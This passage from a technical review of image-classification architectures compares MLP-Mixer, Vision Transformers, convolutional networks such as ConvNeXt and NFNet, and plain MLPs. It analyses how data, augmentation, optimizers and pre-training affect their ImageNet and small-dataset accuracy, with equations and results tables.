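U₍∗,ᵢ₎ = X₍∗,ᵢ₎ + W₂ σ(W₁ LN(X)₍∗,ᵢ₎),  for each channel i = 1 … C

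Y₍ⱼ,∗₎ = U₍ⱼ,∗₎ + W₄ σ(W₃ LN(U)₍ⱼ,∗₎),  for each patch j = 1 … S

The subscript (∗, i) means column i, and (j, ∗) means row j. The first equation is the token-mixing MLP, which replaces attention and uses weights W₁ and W₂ that don't depend on the image. The second is the channel-mixing MLP.

Hayase and Karakida (2023), in *Understanding MLP-Mixer as a Wide and Sparse MLP*, worked out exactly how Mixer differs from a plain MLP by flattening the table into one long list. For two patches and two channels, listed channel by channel, a token-mixing matrix W becomes

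```
W  =  | w1  w2 |        flattened:  | w1  w2  0   0  |
      | w3  w4 |                    | w3  w4  0   0  |
                                    | 0   0   w1  w2 |
                                    | 0   0   w3  w4 |
```

When Mixer's weight matrices are flattened to act on the whole table of patches and channels, most entries are zero and the rest repeat, as in the matrix for a convolution. Mixer-B/16 has a table of 196 patches and 768 channels. In its token-mixing matrices, only one entry in 768 can be nonzero, and each weight appears 768 times. In its channel-mixing matrices, only one entry in 196 can be nonzero. A single dense layer mapping the whole table to another of the same size would need about 22.7 billion weights, whereas the two MLPs in a Mixer-B/16 layer have 4.9 million between them and the complete network has 59 million.

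Some of Mixer's advantage over a dense MLP may come from sparsity alone. Hayase and Karakida compared Mixers with MLPs from which they had randomly removed connections. The two developed similar internal features, and both became more accurate as they got wider with the same number of connections. At the largest widths the randomly sparse MLPs fell behind, perhaps because they were harder to train.

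Dividing images into patches also builds in a prior. Tolstikhin and colleagues' code implements Mixer's first step as a convolution that moves by a full patch width at a time. Shuffling the pixels of every image in the same way therefore lowers Mixer's accuracy, though it makes no difference to a plain MLP. Mixer has weaker priors than a CNN but still has some, so its results can't settle what happens to a network with none.

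### The gap between Mixer and the Vision Transformer

Tolstikhin and colleagues pre-trained Mixer on the same three datasets. At the Large size, the gap by which Mixer trailed ViT shrank with each larger dataset. All scores below are for 224×224 images.

| Pre-training data | Epochs | Extra augmentation and regularization | Mixer-L/16 (%) | ViT-L/16 (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 300 | Yes | 71.76 | 76.11 | 4.35 |
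| ImageNet-21k | 300 | Yes | 82.89 | 84.46 | 1.57 |
| JFT-300M | 14 | No | 84.82 | 85.63 | 0.81 |

The rows differ in more than the number of images. A network processes about 380 million images, counting repeats, in 300 epochs on ImageNet, and about 4.2 billion in either 300 epochs on ImageNet-21k or 14 epochs on JFT-300M. The first and larger drop in the gap therefore came with 11 times as much training and 11 times as many distinct images. The amount of training is about the same in the second and third rows, but the third row lacks the extra augmentation and regularization.

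Among the smaller networks, ViT-B/16's lead over Mixer-B/16 grew from 3.2 points to 4.0 when pre-training moved from ImageNet to ImageNet-21k. Among the larger ones, Mixer-H/14 came within 0.3 points of ViT-H/14 after pre-training on JFT-300M, with less than half the training time. Mixer evidently needed both more data and a larger network to come close to ViT.

Even for the Large networks, three pairs of scores can't show whether Mixer was catching up with ViT or both were approaching the same limit. Mixer's error was 1.18 times ViT's in the first row and 1.06 times in the last. But if 12 points of each network's error were irreducible, the ratio of their reducible errors would be almost constant, at 1.37 in the first row and 1.34 in the last. A floor of 12 points is possible at this resolution, where ViT-H/14 still had an error of 13.35%. With a floor of 10 points, the ratio would fall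 from 1.31 to 1.19.

Tolstikhin and colleagues ran a better-controlled experiment, training three Mixers for the same number of steps on random subsets holding 3%, 10% and 30% of JFT-300M, and on the whole of it. Training therefore went through the smallest subset 233 times and the full collection 7 times. The researchers then fitted a linear classifier to the frozen features, using five ImageNet images per class. On the smallest subset, of about 9 million images, all the Mixers overfitted badly, meaning that they fitted the training images much better than new ones. The BiT ResNets overfitted less. As the data grew, the two Large Mixers improved faster than the ResNet. Mixer-L/16 was still improving when the ResNet levelled off, and its gap to ViT-L/16 shrank.

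This experiment varied only the number of distinct images, so it is evidence that the designs differ in how much they gain from data. Tolstikhin and colleagues speculated that attention might push a network towards functions that fit natural images less well than those Mixer learns. If so, an unsuitable prior would become a handicap once there was enough data to do without it.

Mixer also caught up with the convolutional baseline, at least on ImageNet's original labels. At high resolution, Mixer-H/14 scored 87.94% on those labels, 0.4 points above the best BiT network. On the corrected ReaL labels, it scored 90.18%, 0.36 points below BiT.

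### How much of the data requirement came from the training recipe

Transformers might have needed so many images because they lacked priors, or because nobody yet knew how to train them on fewer. Within months of ViT's publication, Touvron, Cord and colleagues (2020) gave strong evidence for the second explanation in *Training data-efficient image transformers & distillation through attention*. They trained DeiT-B, which has the same architecture as ViT-B, on ImageNet alone in about two days on a single machine with eight GPUs. It reached 81.8% accuracy at the standard resolution and 83.1% at 384×384. Dosovitskiy and colleagues had reached 77.9% at 384×384 with the same architecture and data.

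Most of the improvement came from heavier augmentation. The recipe randomly distorts each image, erases parts of it, and blends it with others, either by averaging two images or by pasting a piece of one into the other. It also puts several altered copies of an image in the same batch. Accuracy fell from 81.8% to 75.8% when Touvron and colleagues left out both kinds of blending, and to 76.5% when they left out the repeated copies. When they removed either random erasing or the random skipping of layers, training failed and accuracy stayed below 5%, although other settings might have prevented this.

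Touvron and colleagues raised the score further with distillation. They added a second token alongside the class token and trained it to reproduce the label predicted by a convolutional teacher, while training the class token on the true label. With this method and a longer training schedule, the Transformer reached 85.2%, a point above a ViT-B that Dosovitskiy and colleagues had pre-trained on 300 million images.

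That score is weaker evidence about priors, because the student may have acquired them from its teacher. The student reached only 81.9% accuracy when its teacher was another DeiT-B with 81.8%, but 82.7% when its teacher was a convolutional network with 80.0%. Distillation also reduced the share of images on which the Transformer disagreed with the convolutional teacher, from 13.3% to 10.2%. Touvron and colleagues thought the convolutional prior was probably the reason.

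The 81.8% without a teacher is better evidence, but it depends on augmentation, which brings in knowledge about images through the data. The teacher CNN, which had a similar number of parameters and trained with the same data and augmentation, scored 82.9%, so convolution still added about a percentage point on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, with only 50,000 images and no pre-training, the CNN scored 98.0% and the Transformer 97.5% after training for up to 7,200 epochs on enlarged images. A Transformer could evidently do well with far fewer images than the 9 million on which the ViTs had lagged badly, given enough augmentation and compute.

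Steiner, Kolesnikov and colleagues (2021), in *How to train your ViT?*, measured how much data could be replaced by augmentation and regularization. They pre-trained ViTs with 28 combinations of the two. The best ViTs trained on ImageNet were about as accurate as ViTs trained without either method on ImageNet-21k, which is ten times larger. With longer training, the best ones on ImageNet-21k matched or beat the original ViTs trained on JFT-300M. Augmentation and regularization reduced the number of images needed to reach a given accuracy, but the compute needed stayed roughly the same.

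Augmentation and regularization could not always replace additional data. On a set of about 3,000 pet photographs, no amount of training from scratch came near the accuracy of a pre-trained ViT. On ImageNet-21k with a short training schedule, augmentation and regularization made all but the largest networks worse. The figure of 9 to 90 million images is therefore specific to one training recipe, but the need for data remained.

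Augmentation wasn't the only thing that could stand in for data. Chen, Hsieh and Gong (2021), in *When Vision Transformers Outperform ResNets without Pre-training or Strong Data Augmentations*, left the data alone and changed the optimizer. They found that ViTs and Mixers trained on ImageNet ended up at sharp minima, where a slight change to the weights raises the training error steeply. Such solutions often generalize badly. Their remedy was sharpness-aware minimization, which looks for weights w whose whole neighbourhood has a low training error L:

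min over w of [ max over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ of L(w + ε) ]

In practice, each step first moves the weights by ε = ρ∇L/‖∇L‖, a distance ρ in the direction that raises the loss L fastest. It then computes the gradient there and uses it to update the original weights.

| Network (ImageNet accuracy, %) | Ordinary optimizer | Sharpness-aware | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 78.5 | 79.3 | 0.8 |
| ViT-B/16 | 74.6 | 79.9 | 5.3 |
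| Mixer-B/16 | 66.4 | 77.4 | 11.0 |

Networks with weaker built-in priors gained more from the better optimizer. With the ordinary optimizer, Mixer had the lowest training error of the three networks but the worst test accuracy, so it could fit the training images but had trouble finding a solution that also worked on new ones. A prior makes such solutions easier to find, and a better optimizer does too, to some extent.

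Small changes to Mixer's design also closed most of its gap to the Transformer without more data. In *ResMLP*, Touvron, Bojanowski and Caron (2021) replaced the token-mixing MLP with a single linear layer and adopted a training recipe like DeiT's. Trained on ImageNet alone, their largest model with 16×16 patches scored 81.0%, against DeiT-B's 81.8%, but it used about 30% more arithmetic per image. A smaller version scored 69.2% with an older ResNet recipe and 76.6% with the DeiT-like one.

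Liu, Dai and colleagues (2021), in *Pay Attention to MLPs*, came closer still with gMLP. In each layer they split the channels into two halves, Z₁ and Z₂, and multiplied one half by a mixture of the other:

s(Z) = Z₁ ⊙ (W Z₂ + b)

Here W combines the patches, and ⊙ multiplies matching entries. The largest gMLP scored 81.6% with fewer parameters than DeiT-B, while Mixer-B/16 reached 77.3% when Liu and colleagues retrained it in their setup. The lack of attention therefore can't explain Mixer's poor results on ImageNet. But ResMLP and gMLP both kept the patches and the shared weights, and Liu and colleagues acknowledged that gMLP still trailed the best convolutional networks.

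In *ViT-5* (2026), Wang, Ren and colleagues trained a plain ViT on ImageNet alone to 84.9% accuracy, compared with 84.3% for ConvNeXt-L, a modern convolutional network. By then, nearly unmodified ViTs had also become the image encoders of large vision-language models such as Qwen3-VL. Priors still help Transformers when data is scarce. In *Spatial Priors via Space Filling Curves* (2026), an added spatial prior brought only marginal gains to base-size ViTs pre-trained on ImageNet, but it substantially improved fine-tuning on small datasets, even for networks with hundreds of millions of parameters.

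## Convolutional networks trained at the same scale, 2022 onwards

When Vision Transformers overtook ResNets on large datasets, many researchers concluded that convolution helps when training images are few but holds a network back when there are many. *ConViT (2021)*, which gave Transformers an adjustable convolutional bias, describes convolutional networks as having "a high performance floor but a potentially lower performance ceiling", and Transformers as the reverse. If this is right, convolutional networks should level off as data and compute grow, while Transformers keep improving. The early comparisons were a poor test of this because most used ResNets, an older design.

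### Hybrids of convolution and attention

*CoAtNet* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2021) provided the most direct evidence for a ceiling on convolutional networks. It compared five networks of similar size and compute, ranging from pure convolution to a Transformer that used convolution only to cut the image into patches. The other three began with convolution and ended with one, two or three stages of attention. Each network trained on ImageNet for 300 epochs and on JFT-300M for 3, without augmentation or regularization. On ImageNet, the networks with more convolution generalized better, and the Transformer generalized by far the worst. On JFT-300M, the purely convolutional network performed worst on both the training images and new ones.

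However, the hybrids with two and three attention stages both beat the Transformer on JFT-300M, so convolution in the early layers still helped with 300 million images. The final ranking may also partly reflect how fast each design learns, because training lasted only three epochs and the Transformer began behind the networks with more convolution and passed them only later.

The attention layers in these networks contain a prior of their own. When patch i collects information from patch j, it gives patch j a weight proportional to

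exp(xᵢᵀxⱼ + w₍ᵢ₋ⱼ₎)

The first term compares the contents of the two patches. The second is a learned number that depends only on the offset between them, so it acts like a convolutional filter as wide as the image. At 384×384 pixels, this second term raised accuracy from 85.3% to 85.7% with training on ImageNet alone and from 87.4% to 87.9% with pre-training on ImageNet-21k. The gain was no smaller with ImageNet-21k, which has ten times as many images.

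The final CoAtNet design has two convolutional stages followed by two attention stages. Pre-trained on ImageNet-21k, it reached 88.56% accuracy on ImageNet, about the same as ViT-H/14 had reached with 23 times as many images. The largest version, pre-trained on JFT-3B, reached 90.88%. NFNet-F4+, the convolutional network that had beaten ViT-H/14 when both were pre-trained on JFT-300M, also took less compute to train. Dai and colleagues list 1,860 core-days on Google's TPU-v3 chips for NFNet-F4+ and 2,500 for the ViT.

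### From ResNet to ConvNeXt

In *A ConvNet for the 2020s*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2022) investigated which differences between ResNets and Transformers affected accuracy. They started with a ResNet-50 and gradually changed it to resemble Swin, a Transformer that computes attention within small windows and works on coarser feature maps in later stages. They did not add attention, so the resulting network, ConvNeXt, was still convolutional.

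| Change, in order | ImageNet accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| ResNet-50 with its original training recipe | 76.1 |
| Transformer-style training recipe | 78.8 |
| More of the layers in the third of four stages | 79.4 |
| First layer cuts the image into 4×4 patches | 79.5 |
| Separate filter for each channel, and more channels | 80.5 |
| Blocks that widen in the middle instead of narrowing | 80.6 |
| Spatial filter moved to the start of each block | 79.9 |
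| Filters of 7×7 instead of 3×3 | 80.6 |
| Smoother nonlinear function (GELU) | 80.6 |
| One nonlinear function per block | 81.3 |
| Fewer normalization layers | 81.4 |
| Layer normalization instead of batch normalization | 81.5 |
| Separate layers for reducing resolution | 82.0 |

The training recipe alone added 2.7 points. It extended training from 90 to 300 epochs, changed the optimizer, and used heavier augmentation and regularization. The design changes added another 3.2 points, taking the network above the 81.3% scored by the Swin model that uses similar compute. Each gain depends on the changes made before it, so the individual gains might differ if the changes were made in another order.

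Few of these changes altered the network's assumptions about images. Larger filters relaxed the assumption of locality, which helped up to a size of 7×7 but no further. Giving each channel its own filter separated the mixing of positions from the mixing of channels, as in MLP-Mixer. Every version still applied the same filters at every position in the image.

Swin itself has some convolutional priors, so Liu and colleagues also built ConvNeXts that keep one resolution throughout, as a plain ViT does. Trained on ImageNet alone, the three sizes scored 79.7%, 82.0% and 82.6%, against 79.8%, 81.8% and 82.6% for ViTs of matching size and compute.

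Convolutional networks didn't fall behind with more data either. With ImageNet-21k pre-training and 384×384 images, ConvNeXt-L scored 87.5% and ViT-L/16 scored 86.8%, with ConvNeXt-L using about half as much computation per image. But ImageNet-21k has only 14 million images, far fewer than were used in the experiments behind the strongest claims for Transformers.

### NFNets on four billion images

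Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023), in *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*, trained convolutional networks at that larger scale. They used NFNets, a family of purely convolutional networks from 2021, without changing the architecture. They pre-trained networks of different depths and widths on JFT-4B for between a quarter of an epoch and eight epochs, tuning the learning rate for each length of training. Each run used between 400 and 110,000 TPU-v4 core-hours.

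The loss on 130,000 held-out images followed a power law in compute, falling roughly along a straight line on logarithmic axes. The line did not visibly flatten over a 275-fold range of compute, so there was no sign of a ceiling. The best results came from increasing network size and the number of epochs at the same rate. Smith and colleagues gave no value for the scaling exponent and trained no Transformers for comparison, so the experiment can't show whether convolutional networks and Transformers have the same exponent.

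After fine-tuning on ImageNet, the largest network, NFNet-F7+, reached 90.3% accuracy. Including several altered copies of each image in the fine-tuning batches raised this to 90.4%. The comparison models are published ViTs, including SoViT-400m/14, whose proportions other researchers had optimized for compute.

| Network | Pre-training data | Estimated TPU-v4 core-hours | ImageNet accuracy (%) |
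|---|---|---|---|
| NFNet-F7+ | JFT-4B | 110,000 | 90.3–90.4 |
| ViT-g/14 | JFT-3B | 120,000 | 90.2 |
| SoViT-400m/14 | JFT-3B | 130,000 | 90.3 |
| ViT-G/14 | JFT-3B | 280,000 | 90.45 |

These figures suggest that the NFNets and ViTs are roughly equal, but they don't justify ranking them. Smith and colleagues estimated the NFNets' compute "by eye" from typical training speeds. They did not retrain the ViTs, which had used a different version of JFT and a different fine-tuning procedure. They also acknowledge that NFNets were optimized for TPU-v4 chips. On the older TPU-v3, they estimate that NFNet-F7+ would need 250,000 core-hours (the paper prints "250", evidently leaving out the thousands), while ViT-g/14 took 210,000. By these estimates, NFNet-F7+ needs about 8% fewer core-hours than ViT-g/14 on TPU-v4 but 19% more on TPU-v3. ImageNet's faulty labels could also hide real differences between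 networks that all score about 90%.

The NFNets matched Transformers after training on billions of images, which counts against the view that convolution holds a model back at this scale. It also counts against the view that convolution's stronger assumptions still save a lot of compute, because the NFNets were not clearly more accurate and did not need clearly less compute.

Smith and colleagues say their work "reinforces the bitter lesson", the view that data and compute matter more than built-in knowledge. They apply this to any "sensibly designed" model, meaning one that is expressive enough and has stable gradients during training. A plain MLP might meet that definition, but their experiment provides no evidence about MLPs. ViTs and NFNets both share weights across the image and start from small neighbourhoods of pixels, so replacing one with the other is a much smaller change than removing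 locality and weight sharing altogether.

### The same data and training for both

Chen, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *ViTamin*, ran the kind of matched comparison that the NFNet study lacked, but with captions instead of class labels. They used CLIP, which trains an image network and a text network together to give a picture and its caption similar vectors. The trained system can then classify an ImageNet picture without fine-tuning, by choosing the class whose name has the vector closest to the picture's. All the networks trained for at most one epoch on DataComp-1B, a public set of 1.28 billion image–text pairs.

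| Image network (ImageNet accuracy without fine-tuning, %) | 128M pairs | 512M | 1.28B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 45.8 | 60.0 | 65.6 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 41.4 | 59.4 | 65.3 |
| CoAtNet-2 | 48.5 | 63.3 | 68.5 |
| ViT-L/16 | 49.4 | 66.4 | 71.9 |
| ConvNeXt-XL | 42.8 | 63.0 | 70.2 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that a pure convolutional network has limited capacity when data is abundant. Their results support this, since with 1.28 billion pairs, moving from the Base to the Large ViT added 6.3 points, while moving from ConvNeXt-B to ConvNeXt-XL added 4.9.

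Their results on dataset size point the other way, with ConvNeXt gaining on ViT as the number of training pairs grew. ConvNeXt-B trailed ViT-B/16 by 4.4 points after 128 million pairs, by 0.6 after 512 million and by 0.3 after 1.28 billion. The larger ConvNeXt went from 6.6 points behind to 1.7. ConvNeXt-B's error also fell from 1.08 times that of ViT-B/16 to 1.01 times, so the gaps did not shrink merely because all the errors were falling. The floor-and-ceiling account predicts the opposite, with convolution ahead at first and behind later. The runs with more pairs were also longer, so ConvNeXt may have benefited from the extra training steps as well as the extra data.

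Patch size mattered more than the choice between convolution and attention at the Base size. ViT-B/32 uses larger patches than ViT-B/16 and about a quarter of the arithmetic. After training on 1.28 billion pairs, it scored 60.1%, 5.5 points below ViT-B/16.

The hybrid CoAtNet-2 beat both pure designs with slightly fewer parameters than either. It made 5% fewer errors than ViT-B/16 after 128 million pairs and 8% fewer after 1.28 billion, so the advantage of adding convolution to attention persisted at this model size. In the Large networks, however, CoAtNet-4's lead over ViT-L/16 fell from 3.1 points after 128 million pairs to 0.4 after 512 million. Chen and colleagues had to halve the batch size for CoAtNet-4 because of memory limits, which may have contributed to the drop.

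### Small datasets, with and without pre-training

The other half of the claim, that convolution gives a higher floor, holds best for networks trained from scratch. *Beyond the Loss Curve (2026)* compares ResNet-18 with ViT-B/16 on images of animal faces, measuring how far each network's predicted class probabilities are from the true ones. As the training set grew from 100 to 40,000 images, this distance fell from 0.160 to 0.026 for the ResNet but only from 0.131 to 0.117 for the ViT. The ViT was more accurate by this measure at 100 images, so the ResNet's advantage came from improving faster as images were added.

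Pre-training can remove most of this difference. *Accuracy Is Not Enough (2026)* compares ResNet50 and ViT-B/16, both starting from pre-trained weights, on 4,000 images of the digestive tract. Their accuracies differed by 0.43 points, with a 90% confidence interval from −0.33 to 1.18.

In *Pretraining and Distillation Matter More Than Architecture Family for Label-Free Single-Cell Classification* (September 2026), Graemer and Di Caprio separated the effects of architecture and pre-training. They suspected that unequal pre-training explained the large convolutional advantage an earlier study had found on LIVECell, a collection of microscope images of living cells. They used the same augmentation and optimization for every network and kept all cells from each source image in a single data split.

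| Network (accuracy on cell images, %) | From scratch | Pre-trained | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B5 (convolutional) | 87.99 | 91.35 | 3.4 |
| ViT-B/16 | 87.8 | 90.5 | 2.7 |

Pre-training added several times as much accuracy as changing the architecture. The best Transformer, ViT-S/8, scored 91.27%, within 0.1 points of the pre-trained EfficientNet-B5. EfficientNet-B0, a convolutional network with only 4 million parameters, reached 90.0% with pre-training and beat the much larger EfficientNet-B5 trained from scratch. Smaller patches also helped, since ViT-S/8 beat the otherwise identical ViT-S/16 by 0.9 points.

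Graemer and Di Caprio ran each experiment with only three random seeds, and they caution that finding no significant difference does not prove the architectures are equal. But the near-tie between models trained from scratch would be unlikely if convolution had a large, general advantage on small datasets.

### What current vision systems use

Plain Transformers now have a small lead among moderately sized networks trained on ImageNet alone. The ViT-5 of Wang and colleagues scored 86.0% at 384×384 pixels, while the best convolutional network in their comparison scored 85.5%. ConvNeXt-L had already reached 85.5% in 2022, so the Transformer benefited from four more years of refinement. Smith and colleagues cite a higher score, 86.8% without extra data, for NFNet-F5, a convolutional network that uses more compute.

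Most vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, use Transformers as their image encoders, and matched tests do not fully explain why. Chen and colleagues called the belief that ViTs scale much better than other designs "common (yet unverified)". Smith and colleagues point to the practical advantage that similar Transformer components can handle several kinds of data.

*Do VLMs Need Vision Transformers?* (Kuo and Cascante-Bonilla, 2026) compares image encoders attached to the same language model. The encoders were all pre-trained on ImageNet and supplied the same number of visual tokens. On a weighted average of question-answering and object-location tests, ViT-B scored 51.4 and the smallest MaxViT, a hybrid of convolution and attention, scored 53.0. VMamba-S, which carries information along several scanning paths across the image, scored 59.3. Commercial systems often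 use encoders trained on far more data, so this ranking may not hold for them.

For DINOv3, Meta trained a ViT with 6.7 billion parameters and distilled it into smaller ViTs and ConvNeXts. The pre-training set contains 1.689 billion images from public Instagram posts, according to *UltraBench 2 (2026)*. *DINOv3 (2025)* reports the smaller models' results at 512×512 pixels. In the table, ObjectNet tests classification on images unlike those in ImageNet, and ADE20k tests how well a network labels each region of a scene.

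| Distilled network | Billions of operations per image | ImageNet ReaL (%) | ObjectNet (%) | ADE20k score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B | 81 | 89.2 | 61.3 | 46.3 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 152 | 89.4 | 65.2 | 47.8 |
| ViT-B | 216 | 89.3 | 64.1 | 51.8 |
| ViT-L | 721 | 90.2 | 74.8 | 54.9 |

ConvNeXt-L slightly outperformed ViT-B on both classification tests with 30% less arithmetic, although it has more than twice as many parameters. ViT-B was clearly better at labelling image regions. ViT-L was the most accurate on every test but used nearly five times as much arithmetic as ConvNeXt-L. All four models learned from a Transformer teacher, which may have favoured the ViTs, since student models in earlier distillation experiments took on some of their teacher's biases.

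## Plain MLPs pre-trained on twelve million images, 2023

In 2023, Bachmann and colleagues tested how much scale can improve a network with no built-in assumptions about images. They pre-trained plain MLPs on ImageNet-21k, then fine-tuned them on smaller datasets, as others had done with Transformers.

Bachmann and colleagues distinguish two hypotheses. The stronger is that "at large scales of compute, having less inductive bias is beneficial for performance", so a plain MLP should eventually overtake networks with more structure. The weaker is that more compute can compensate for a lack of inductive bias. They claim strong evidence for the weaker hypothesis but say their experiments are too small to test the stronger one, because they expect MLPs to need about as much scale as Transformers and Mixers needed to overtake convolutional networks.

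The study was also meant to test an assumption in deep learning theory. Most mathematical work on deep learning studies MLPs, because their equations are simple, and assumes that the results are informative about the networks people use. Hardly anyone had checked whether MLPs behave like those networks under modern training.

### The architecture

The researchers resized every image to 64×64 pixels, so each became a flat list of 64 × 64 × 3 = 12,288 numbers. The first layer, a linear embedding, multiplies this list by a matrix of about 12.6 million weights to produce 1,024 numbers. At the usual 224×224 pixels, the matrix would need 154 million weights, more than the researchers' largest network has in total.

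A series of identical blocks follows. Each one changes the list z of 1,024 numbers to

z + W_c σ(W_e LN(z))

LN is layer normalization. W_e expands the list to 4,096 numbers, the nonlinear function σ acts on each of them, and W_c reduces the list back to 1,024. The block is called an inverted bottleneck because it is widest in the middle. Like the network that Lin and colleagues built in 2015, it alternates wide nonlinear layers with narrow linear ones. A skip connection adds the original z to the result, which lets information and error signals bypass the block and makes deep networks easier to train.

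Each block has about 8.4 million weights. Including the embedding and a final layer for about 11,000 classes, a six-block network has 74 million parameters and a twelve-block network has 124 million.

Bachmann and colleagues concede that skip connections and bottlenecks arguably add a little inductive bias. But neither depends on where a pixel sits in the image, so shuffling the pixels still makes no difference. The additions improve accuracy. With about 70 million parameters and the same pre-training, a standard MLP without them reached 87.1% on CIFAR-10 and 30.2% on ImageNet, while the inverted-bottleneck version reached 90.0% and 36.2%.

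### The training recipe

The researchers pre-trained for 800 epochs on the cleaned version of ImageNet-21k, which has about 12 million images, so the network processed nearly 10 billion images, counting repeats. At 450 seconds per epoch, the twelve-block network would need about 100 hours on the single GPU they used.

The optimizer was Lion, which Google researchers had found through an automated search and described in *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* (2023). Lion keeps a running average m of past gradients. If g is the current gradient, θ the weights, η the learning rate and λ the strength of weight decay, each step computes

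θ ← θ − η(sign(0.9m + 0.1g) + λθ)

m ← 0.99m + 0.01g

Apart from weight decay, the Lion optimizer moves every weight by the same distance η, and the gradient determines only the direction. Networks with weaker priors tend to gain more from Lion. Compared with AdamW, a common optimizer, it raised ImageNet accuracy by 0.1 points for ResNet-50 and by 2.0 points for both ViT-B/16 and Mixer-B/16, without heavy augmentation. Bachmann and colleagues found that their MLPs also did worse with Adam or AdamW than with Lion.

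The MLPs were trained with label smoothing of 0.3, which takes 30% of the target probability from the correct class and spreads it evenly over all classes to discourage overconfident predictions. Removing it lowered accuracy only slightly, from 74.6% to 72.2% on CIFAR-100 and from 36.2% to 35.7% on ImageNet. Replacing layer normalization with batch normalization lowered accuracy by 0.3 to 1.9 points, depending on the dataset.

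The augmentation consisted of random flips, random crops and MixUp, which blends two images xᵢ and xⱼ and their labels yᵢ and yⱼ in the same random proportion r:

x = r xᵢ + (1 − r) xⱼ,  y = r yᵢ + (1 − r) yⱼ

The researchers fine-tuned the network for another 50 epochs with stochastic gradient descent, using a learning rate ten times higher for the new final layer than for the other layers.

### Accuracy with and without pre-training

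The results below include TinyImageNet, a 200-class subset of ImageNet with images of 64×64 pixels. All the MLPs are 1,024 units wide.

| Network and training (test accuracy, %) | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, 6 blocks, from scratch, no augmentation | 58.1 | 30.5 | 8.9 | 8.7 |
| MLP, 6 blocks, from scratch, augmented | 75.4 | 50.4 | 31.2 | 31.7 |
| MLP, 6 blocks, pre-trained, no augmentation | 69.9 | 43.0 | 47.1 | 15.2 |
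| MLP, 6 blocks, pre-trained, augmented | 91.5 | 76.4 | 62.7 | 38.7 |
| MLP, 12 blocks, pre-trained, augmented | 94.2 | 80.0 | 69.9 | 43.3 |
| The same, averaged over 100 crops | 95.5 | 82.6 | 73.1 | 51.5 |
| ResNet18, from scratch, augmented | 93.2 | 75.6 | 68.9 | 69.7 |

Without pre-training, the MLPs trailed ResNet18, a small convolutional network, by 18 points on CIFAR-10 and by 38 on ImageNet. Even with 5,000 epochs of augmented training, the MLP scored lower on CIFAR-10 than the earlier MLPs of Lin and colleagues (78.6%) and Neyshabur (85.2%).

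With pre-training, the six-block network gained 16 points on CIFAR-10 and 26 on CIFAR-100, and the twelve-block network outperformed ResNet18 on every dataset in the table except ImageNet. Features learned from one large collection evidently transferred well to other tasks.

Pre-training raised the augmented six-block MLP's ImageNet accuracy by only 7 points, from 31.7% to 38.7%. The network trained from scratch processed about 6.4 billion images, counting repeats, so the pre-trained one had only about 1.5 times as much training but nearly ten times as many distinct images. Doubling the number of blocks added another 4.6 points.

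Bachmann and colleagues suggest that MLPs struggle with ImageNet's fine distinctions between classes, especially at low resolution. They also noticed that objects are often off-centre in ImageNet but usually centred in CIFAR-10. To test whether this contributed, they averaged the network's scores over 100 random crops of each test image. Accuracy rose by 8.2 points on ImageNet but only 1.3 on CIFAR-10, so they concluded that MLPs have trouble locating the object.

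The evidence for this explanation is weaker than it looks, because the MLP made far fewer errors on CIFAR-10 to begin with. Averaging over crops removed about 22% of its errors there, compared with about 14% on ImageNet. Some of the gain may also have nothing to do with the object's position, since averaging many predictions tends to improve classifiers.

Crop averaging also gives the MLP some of the structure it lacks. Running one network at many positions is a form of weight sharing, and averaging the results makes the prediction less dependent on the object's position. *How Much Data Are Augmentations Worth?* (Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues, 2022) lists averaging predictions over altered copies as one way to build an invariance into a network. The 51.5% is therefore the accuracy of an MLP with a little structure added at test time, which requires running the network 100 times per image.

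### How fair the comparison with ResNet18 is

The abstract of *Scaling MLPs* reports 95% on CIFAR-10, 82% on CIFAR-100 and 58% on ImageNet ReaL, and concludes that scale can compensate for a lack of inductive bias. All three figures were obtained by averaging over 100 crops. Scoring against ReaL, the set of corrected ImageNet labels, also raises the ImageNet result from 51.5% to 57.9%.

Convolutional networks gain about as much as plain MLPs from ReaL's corrected labels. Bachmann and colleagues used ReaL because convolutional networks may have adapted to the quirks of the original labels, while plain MLPs have had no chance to. In *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, a ResNet-50 trained with SGD scored 76.2% on the original labels and 82.4% on ReaL, a gain of 6.2 points, compared with 6.4 for the MLP. The ResNet-50 led the MLP by about 25 points on either set.

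The MLP and ResNet18 each had an advantage in this comparison. The MLP had trained on 12 million extra images, while ResNet18 had trained only on the target dataset. But ResNet18 received images at their original resolution, which put the MLP at a disadvantage on ImageNet, where shrinking the images removed detail. Resolution can't explain the MLP's poor results when trained from scratch on CIFAR and TinyImageNet, because those images are already no larger than 64×64.

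ResNet18 was also easy to beat by 2023. Wightman, Touvron and Jégou (2021), in *ResNet strikes back*, trained an ordinary ResNet-50 to 80.4% on ImageNet with an up-to-date recipe and no extra data. It scored 29 points higher than the best MLP and had about a fifth as many parameters. On CIFAR-10, the convolutional network that Touvron and colleagues trained without extra data had reached 98.0%, so the pre-trained MLP made more than twice as many errors.

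Transformers pre-trained on ImageNet-21k make a closer comparison.

| Network pre-trained on ImageNet-21k | Parameters (millions) | Pre-training epochs | Fine-tuning resolution | ImageNet (%) | ReaL (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, 12 blocks, averaged over 100 crops | 124 | 800 | 64×64 | 51.5 | 57.9 |
| ViT-B/16, trained with Lion | 87 | 90 | 384×384 | 84.45 | 88.84 |

The ViT was 33 points more accurate on ImageNet than the plain MLP, with the same optimizer and nearly the same images. Some of the gap comes from resolution, since the ViT received 36 times as many pixels. A ViT also does far more arithmetic per image than an MLP of similar size. The comparison gives a better idea of how far the plain MLP was behind the networks people were using, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the architecture.

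These problems don't refute the weaker hypothesis, because compensating for a missing prior means supplying something else in its place. On CIFAR and TinyImageNet, 12 million labelled images and a much larger network made up for the structure of ResNet18, but on ImageNet they did not. The results therefore show that the gap can close on easier tasks when only the MLP gets the extra data, but not that it closes when both networks have the same data.

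### Augmentation as a hidden prior

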